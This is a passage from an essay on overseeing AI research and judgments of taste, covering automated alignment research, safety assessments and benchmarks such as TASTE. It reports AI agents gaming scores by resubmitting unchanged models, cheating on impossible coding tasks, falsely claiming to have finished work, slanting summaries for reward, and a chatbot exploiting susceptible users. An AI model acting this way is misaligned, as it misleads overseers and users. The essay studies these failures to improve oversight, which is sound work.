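The narrow view would leave the open choices in an answer to preference learning, and the wide view would have somebody judge them. The randomisation game instead restricts how a system makes those choices, without anyone deciding which option is in better taste. The developers only need to prevent the system from consistently using such choices for a purpose of its own. If two openings score equally well, they don't need to know which is better, or even notice that the opening was a choice. The same applies, less strictly, to a penalty for departing from human choices, although that penalty takes people's habits as its standard.

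Choosing at random among tied answers would help most against a slant that builds up over many answers, whether a system intends it or has merely picked it up in training. But the slants cancel out only if the options lean in opposite directions. If a summary that buries the bleeding risk tied with one that states it clearly, choosing between them with equal odds would only halve the number of misled readers, and a patient who received the wrong version would be no better off. Developers may also want some of these choices to be consistent. A hospital could reasonably insist that every summary put risks in the same place.

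The method also depends on the visible reward, because it randomises only among answers with similar scores. In the earlier example, readers scored the slanted summary at 0.8 and the faultless one at 0.7. Unless the developers treated that difference as negligible, the method would not randomise between the two, and the system could keep producing slanted summaries until somebody corrected the preference score.

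## Can uncheckable judgments be separated from checkable work?

In a one-paragraph summary, an overseer can usually find the part that no check covers by rereading it. A research project takes weeks and involves thousands of small decisions, and an unexamined choice made on the first day can determine the final report's conclusions. The view that oversight should judge only checkable, high-stakes failures has to work for these projects too, which requires overseers to know where the uncheckable parts are so they can leave them alone.

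Researchers have debated this question most directly in the case of AI systems that do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. A leading plan for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. A mistake about which parts need human judgment could then affect decisions about whether the next system is safe to release.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

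The debate relies on Jan Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. On a crisp task, experts can verify success and reliably agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who adopt the distinction, give as examples proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack such clear criteria. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum.

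Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks only when they are also hard to supervise, meaning that people judge the results in a systematically flawed way. They count ordinary writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, although the crowdworkers' trust in assertive summaries suggests that this depends on the writing. Their example of collective misjudgment is the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travels through, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

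In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike conceded that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. He wasn't sure why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add.

Leike still thought that an automated alignment researcher was close, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in much of the field. One measure, the "performance gap recovered", is used when a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong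 Researcher* that AI agents working on this problem outperformed human researchers. A reader of Leike's essay objected that being able to compute such a number doesn't mean it reflects the hard problem people care about.

Where no measure exists, Leike suggested writing a rubric and refining it until it is hard to exploit. He also suggested ways to cope with poor research taste (a poor sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing), such as training models on examples of good taste. Developers could also let models try many things, keep the interesting findings and replicate those many times.

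Failing that, Leike thought that automating the engineering would still help enormously, since decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Suppose they take up 5%, and AI does everything else instantly. A researcher could then run 20 projects in the time one takes now, spending all of that time on matters of taste. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, because choosing the wrong experiment can be as quick as choosing the right one.

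Leike has also written on X that most alignment research isn't very crisp and that evaluating it requires research taste. His team gave its agents a scalable oversight problem partly because it hoped that progress there would let them take on fuzzier work.

### Judgment in every step

Jacob Pfau of UK AISI, a co-author of *Unexploitable search*, commented on *Alignment is not solved*. He too expected AI to speed up alignment research soon, but thought the essay had overlooked a structural risk.

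He argued that fuzzy judgment occurs throughout research, so nobody could audit it separately. When a model writes a new codebase, it decides how to structure the code readably, what to plot, and which patterns are worth mentioning. Long crisp tasks are full of such decisions. Leike's remedies assume that somebody can find the fuzzy judgments and check them. If they occur everywhere, there are too many to double-check.

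Pfau also expected mistakes in these judgments to become harder to correct. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise each other. That protection disappears if one model or a few closely related models do most of the work. Supervision may also get weaker as models improve. At present, models can learn from people's writing how verifiable work relates to good judgment. For example, mathematicians publish explanations along with their proofs, which show what a clear explanation of a correct proof looks like. Once models go beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and preference data will have more influence.

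Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern, but he expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still review the important results. When reviewers notice a shared error, they can change the models' instructions to avoid it. He wrote that most of the many fuzzy decisions "arguably don't matter that much". He didn't share Pfau's worry about weakening supervision at human level, since developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same work. He thought going far beyond human level would be a problem for the automated researcher to solve.

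Leike is probably right that most of these decisions matter little, but an overseer needs to know which ones do matter. Suppose two of a project's 200 judgment calls could reverse its conclusion. A reviewer who checks 20 at random will miss both about 81% of the time, while one who can identify the 20 most consequential calls will find both with the same effort. Leike's plan is reasonable if reviewers can identify those calls, but much weaker if they have to check at random.

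Correlation can even help a reviewer. If a model makes the same bad call in ten projects, and the reviewer checks a random tenth of the calls in each, they have a 65% chance of seeing that call at least once. But they still have to recognise it as bad, and a reviewer with the same blind spot as the model could approve it every time.

Pfau answered that models might become too good in ways nobody can follow. A new doctoral student mostly does calculations and experiments that follow clearly from earlier work. Established researchers rely more on a sense of what will prove useful, which they find hard to put into words. A model that produces many papers' worth of research in a week could develop such a sense very quickly. People would then have to either let the model direct the research by a taste they can't understand or give up much of the promised productivity of automation.

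This reply also affects Leike's plan for models to learn from human researchers. A model could start with their taste and move away from it through its own experience. Continually training the model on human judgments might keep its taste familiar, but Pfau thought this could make it unacceptably worse at research.

### Safety assessments that are wrong by accident

Pfau and three colleagues developed these concerns into a longer argument in the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. They set aside deliberate sabotage, including deliberate misuse of open choices, and considered agents that aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Such agents could still mislead everyone about whether the next system is safe.

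In the plan they examine, AI agents and human researchers study the next generation of agents and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agents are scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. A mistake in one assessment can lead to unsafe agents helping with the next one.

Each assessment depends on two hard judgments. The first is how much substitutes such as honesty tests reveal about the real system, since researchers can't measure directly whether a powerful system would do serious harm. The second is how to combine all the findings into one estimate.

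Human researchers can also get both judgments wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to catch. The most familiar is that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Solutions for very powerful systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow. Finally, agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues also write that the volume of AI research could put reviewers under pressure and hide connections between findings.

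Current models already make cruder errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. This resembles the overselling that Greenblatt of Redwood Research described. These errors show that models produce unreliable work, but people can still catch many of them fairly easily, so they don't yet show that the unreliable parts will escape careful review.

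Combining the findings is difficult even when every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be scheming or not, and that each reassuring result is half as likely if it is scheming. With n independent papers, the odds that it is scheming fall to 1 in favour against 2ⁿ. Now suppose there is a probability q that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce reassuring results as often as a safe one. The odds of scheming are then

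q + (1 − q)/2ⁿ to 1.

With q at 10%, the probabilities are as follows.

| Reassuring papers | Risk of scheming if the papers are independent | Risk if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

After ten papers, treating the evidence as independent makes the risk look about 90 times smaller than it is. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce the true risk, but one good test of the theory could reduce it substantially. Somebody has to notice that the papers share a theory, though, and reviewers who check each paper separately may never compare the papers' assumptions.

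An agent could select a few key papers to give people less evidence to combine, but their conclusion would then depend on the agent's judgment of which papers are key. Debate and similar methods divide a hard question into easier ones, which helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a specially trained model is to the real system. These methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

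Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't measure how often this happens. Human research fields have shared assumptions too, and the 10% in the calculation could be just as high for papers written by people. Their argument does show that checking each piece of work, however well, isn't enough to make the overall conclusion safe.

### One model, with and without a score to improve

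Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how far AI agents can do research by themselves. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, but only one gave the agents a score to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, they chose three to five tests for the agents to work on. Five agents read a survey of the literature and proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

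The score was the percentage by which training closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. An agent that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This made it harder to succeed by fixing a fault on only some of the tests.

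The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults, according to Anthropic's summary. The fixes also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly every case, the fixes reduced the fault in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour.

28 safety researchers also proposed fixes for seven of the faults. The agents' best fix beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

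A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating.

In an early trial closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve and the score used in this comparison, so the result could partly reflect learning to score well on Petri.

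These results support Leike's claim that AI can do useful alignment research once somebody has made success measurable. But people had already made many of the fuzzy decisions by choosing the faults, the tests, the scoring rule and the abilities that training mustn't damage. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the researchers wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper instead contrasts evaluations specified in advance with open-ended human judgment. The paper's wording is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, and that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault has no benchmark.

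In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent research questions instead of tasks with a score. The questions were central to two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it usually handles. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and credit for GPUs. Original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

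They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, apart from a software bug that the researchers had to fix. The agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do with these skills. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the other project, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no approach of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

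Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing. The agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This fits the argument that honest agents can reach badly unsupported conclusions. In a safety assessment, the same mistake would be to conclude that a system isn't scheming because a few tests found no scheming.

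The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But the AI reviewers listed the most serious objections alongside many minor ones, much as the AI reviews at AAAI-26 overemphasised small issues. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

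The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, many of the same problems appeared, although that agent did find realistic data. They plan further tests with newer models.

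Both sides can cite this result. The agents succeeded at the crisp work and failed at the fuzzy work, so Leike's distinction matches a real difference in what they can do. Human review also caught the failures, as he expected. But the bad judgments were in the choice of data and comparisons, and the experiments' code ran properly, so checking the code would not have caught them. The people who did catch them had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because such grading takes experts days. Few results in a large automated research programme would get that much attention.

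### Changing one choice at a time

Researchers can test whether a judgment call matters by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. This is more direct than arguing about fuzzy judgments in general. Both studies contain such comparisons, though some are better controlled than others.

| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Start from a human researcher's idea | Similar performance, with 30 runs of each kind |
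| Chen and colleagues | Work towards one test instead of several | The improvement no longer generalised |
| Chen and colleagues | Remove the survey of the literature | Gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, with one run each |
| Chen and colleagues | Remove internet access | No detectable loss, with one run each |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Give a rival method the same training budget | The personas paper's main claim no longer held |

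These results suggest that an overseer who sorted decisions by how fuzzy they sounded would have reviewed the wrong ones. A human idea for the research direction made no difference to the agents' results, at least when they had a score to guide them and a survey of earlier work to read, even though choosing a direction sounds like the purest case of research taste. Two choices that sound like technical details, the number of tests and the training budget of a rival method, did change the conclusion.

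To apply this test to new research, a developer would list the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which data to include or when to stop exploring, then swap in one alternative at a time and rerun the work. If no reasonable alternative changes the conclusion, a reviewer can leave that choice alone with some confidence. If an alternative does change it, somebody has to judge which option is better, because the test shows only that the conclusion depends on the choice.

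The reruns need repeating because results vary by chance. If a conclusion changes in 10% of identical reruns, changing 20 irrelevant choices once each will make about two of them look important. Running each change three times would take 60 runs. If each run takes half an hour on one GPU, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, that is 30 GPU-hours. The last experiment in the personas project took nine hours on three GPUs, and 60 runs of that size would take 1,620 GPU-hours.

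Changing one choice at a time also misses choices that matter only in combination. Twenty choices form 190 pairs, and if each choice has two options, they form more than a million combinations. Developers could test the pairs that seem most likely to matter, but picking them takes judgment too.

Researchers won't test a choice that nobody lists, and the assumptions everyone shares are the easiest to leave off the list. They could ask people from other fields, or models with different training, to suggest alternatives. This would help most with the correlated errors that concern Pfau, because an outsider is more likely to question a theory that all ten papers assume.

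Rerunning an experiment can't settle some judgments. Suppose an agent passes every honesty test, but researchers disagree about whether those tests show how it would behave with real power. The safety assessment depends on that judgment, but the only direct test is to give the agent that power, so people have to decide without running that test.

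## How reliably can people and models judge taste?

When no experiment can settle a question, overseers have to rely on somebody's judgment, so it matters whether anyone's is good enough. The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026. It measures how often language models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026).

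### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read them and inferred questions that might have prompted them. The team settled on 45 questions, some of which it had written itself, and had the model write three new proposals for each.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores.

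Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a better test than comparing partners with each other, because one may have given way to the other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
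| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline result is a rise in agreement from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence judgments after it. But across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion. The conversations may have taught researchers which of their judgments to trust, without making the judgments better overall. That would still help an overseer decide when to rely on someone.

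Even this reading is uncertain, because the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, and a rise from 59% could easily be chance. One researcher accounted for roughly half of those comparisons, and that person agreed with others on 59% of all their solo judgments and 62% of their confident judgments after discussion. Averaging partners' solo scores gave only 57%, so if the improvement is real, the discussion produced it.

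The team built the benchmark from pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. It limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores on these pairs matched the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

That estimate is rough. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The team could also have dropped different pairs when a proposal appeared too often, which would have given estimates from 70% to 82%.

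### What the filters leave out

The 77% figure applies to the easy cases. After discussion, both researchers had a preference in 285 comparisons between proposals written for the same question. The confidence filter leaves 58 of these, and the two-point gap leaves 18, or about 6%. Someone choosing between research projects will mostly face comparisons like the ones the filters removed, and on those the researchers agreed no more often than chance.

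The filters also leave labels from only six of the ten researchers, and one of the six supplied 38 of the 92. The other researchers' scores served only to check these labels.

High agreement wouldn't show that the labels are correct, either. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows whether the preferred ones would have taught the field more. The ten researchers came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre, and they may share mistaken ideas about which research is promising, as nineteenth-century physicists shared a mistaken belief in the aether. A model with the same mistaken ideas would then outscore one without them on the benchmark. Baig and colleagues mention other work that measures research taste by citations, publication or the results of experiments. Of these, only experimental results don't depend on other researchers' opinions.

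The researchers' reasons for disagreeing may be the most useful finding for the dispute about scope. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or an AI system will behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
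| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Doubt about how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the second cause looks much like taste. In one example, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reason, and neither changed their mind. But nearly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which people can correct by looking again. Different expectations are disagreements about facts, even if nobody can establish those facts yet. If the model's sorting is roughly right, more than half of the apparent differences in research taste involved someone who was mistaken or badly informed.

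### How well models predicted the researchers

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each score has an interval of about ±10 points, so the ranking is unreliable.

Even the best score may be partly luck. A model that guessed would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs (60%) right about 4% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one did that well. But models tend to make similar choices, which lowers this chance, and Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. So Fable 5 probably has some ability here, but not much.

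Some of the gap comes from a mistake that developers could correct. The researchers and the models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

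### Judging style without mistakes to go by

Creative writing comes closer to pure taste than research proposals, which contain plenty of facts, especially if researchers first remove the differences that anybody could check. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) removed such differences in *Beyond Correctness* when they built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of model-written texts such as stories, poems and advertisements. They screened out texts with bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request, and rejected pairs of very different lengths. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

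| Type of judge | Average accuracy, English | Average accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models that give only a score | 52% | 53% |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning first | 67% | 62% |
| Fourteen general language models | 55% | 52% |

According to Ying and colleagues, reward models reach 95% on a standard benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. When those cues were removed, ordinary reward models did hardly better than chance. This is a problem for the narrow view, which leaves the reward model to judge taste, the thing it seems to judge worst. Even if the result is only dull prose, training still pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which need not be anything readers value.

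The paper's summary compares an average of 52.7% for score-only reward models, across both languages, with 81.8% for those that reason first. But 81.8% is one model's score in one language, and the other two reasoning models scored 57% and 62.5% in English. The averages also obscure some real ability, since the best general model scored 69% on the 1,200 English pairs, where guessing would rarely score above 53%.

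There are other reasons for caution. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so length was still a clue to which text was preferred. Two different reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Only four annotators judged the English texts, so a model scores well by agreeing with those four people. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), by other researchers, already builds on their judgments by including 263 of the pairs.

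*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger crowd. It took stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. To make the comparison fairer, it used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. It also balanced the stories' lengths, because the more popular story had been the longer one in 65% of pairs.

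Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, agreed with the voters on 73% of 2,480 pairs. Reward models trained on the forum's older stories reached 78%. These trained models had learned the taste of the forum that supplied the test, so their score can't be compared directly with the much lower results on WritingPreferenceBench.

In a second experiment, that taste carried over poorly. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowdworkers preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Because these stories were the extremes of a large set, the gap should have been wider if the reward model's ratings had matched the crowdworkers' taste. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the benchmark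 reflects what those groups like.

### When experts and other readers disagree

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed two groups of readers the same short literary excerpts, each imitating a well-known author. One group was 28 writers trained in leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programmes, and the other was 516 college-educated people from an online research panel. Readers chose between an excerpt by an MFA-trained writer and one by a model without knowing which was which.

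The table gives the share of choices that went to the model's excerpt. The figures for ordinary prompting follow from the published odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Model with ordinary prompting | Model trained further on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| MFA readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
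| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, the two groups reached opposite verdicts on quality. Training a reward model on the general readers' choices would move the model towards prose that the MFA readers disliked. If a developer mixed the two groups' choices, the general readers' preferences would prevail unless MFA readers supplied about a quarter of the data. Deciding whom to recruit is therefore a decision about taste, even if nobody on the project sees it that way.

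The MFA readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 for quality with ordinary prompting, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. In one sense the experts saw something the others missed, since they tended to reject excerpts that an automatic detector classified as AI writing. Clichés explained a small part of this, but a reader who doesn't mind clichés isn't making a mistake. The experts also had similar training, had written the human excerpts themselves (though nobody judged their own) and knew what their profession admires, all of which would make them agree whether or not there is a right answer. Over thousands of judgments, the general readers clearly favoured the model, so their choices weren't just noise.

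Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. Most lay readers cared more about readability and elaborate sentences, while most experts cared more about themes, rhythm and shifts of emotion.

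In those datasets, business students preferred AI-written film synopses to human ones 58% of the time, while literary experts preferred AI stories only 2% of the time. That comparison exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the students compared the AI texts with the work of average writers and the experts compared theirs with stories from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave everyone the same excerpts, so their evidence is stronger.

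For the blood-thinner summary, it isn't even obvious who the experts are. A cardiologist knows how serious the bleeding risk is, but may be a poor judge of whether the summary gives patients the wrong idea of it, because the cardiologist already knows the figures. A panel of doctors could agree that the emphasis is fine and still be wrong about how patients will understand it.

### More accurate, or only more uniform?

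Judges of taste can come to agree more often without becoming more accurate, so agreement is easy to mistake for progress. Two judges who are each independently right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of cases. If one then always defers to the other, they will agree every time but still be right only 70% of the time.

Discussion is the most promising way to improve accuracy because it can expose a misreading or tell someone about earlier work. Correcting these mistakes should help whether or not the two people end up agreeing. But when they disagree because they expect different things of a technique, discussion may only spread the opinion of whoever argues better. TASTE can't separate these effects because it measured only agreement. It found that discussion didn't make judgments more uniform overall.

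Evidence is mixed on whether writing out reasons makes models better judges. The best judge on WritingPreferenceBench wrote out its reasoning first, but among the general models on that benchmark, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy (0.08). Fein and colleagues' reward models did worse when asked for reasons. They matched Reddit's voters 78% of the time when they gave only a verdict, and 72% when they first wrote an explanation in the style of GPT-4.1. Perhaps the models' reasons have little to do with what makes people like a story. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead uses critiques written by people and includes LitBench among its tests, although a higher score on LitBench would again mean closer agreement with Reddit. Reasons are more valuable for letting other people check a judgment. If a reader writes that the summary never compares the bleeding cases with the prevented strokes, others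 can confirm it.

A critic can be fitted to one evaluator, using that person's past judgments to predict what they would object to. Its purpose is to preserve the differences between people, rather than to be accurate or make judgments uniform. This suits the dull opening, where each reader's own opinion is the only standard, and it avoids imposing the majority's taste on everyone. Marco and colleagues fitted models to individual readers, and their work suggests that such preferences are regular enough to learn, at least in part.

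TASTE ran a small test in which current models predicted a particular researcher's scores, with and without seeing earlier judgments by the researchers. With those judgments, Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, Fable 5 stayed about the same, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggested that they often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to favour. A more accurate critic would also copy people's oversights. If a doctor habitually skims the last line of a summary, a critic that imitates the doctor perfectly will miss the bleeding figures too. A system that could predict exactly what each person would miss could exploit them, as the chatbot did with the users it learned to recognise as susceptible.

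Members of expert panels reliably agree with each other, partly because the organisers work to make them agree. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench had eight hours of training, which included scoring 50 examples with agreed answers and discussing where they differed. This training makes their labels more consistent, but it also teaches them the organisers' idea of good writing. A panel adds accuracy only where its members know something relevant that other people don't, and adding members won't remove an error they all learned from the same teachers.

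Researchers could test which of these methods improve accuracy on cases where they can find the answer independently. For research proposals, they could ask judges to choose between two planned experiments, then run both and see which was more informative, although people would have to agree on what counts as informative. Judgments of emphasis are easier to test, because a trial with patients can show which of two versions of a drug summary misleads. Doctors, lay readers and models could try to predict the result, with and without discussion. A few dozen such pairs would be expensive, but they could be reused to test every new judge, as long as developers kept them out of training.
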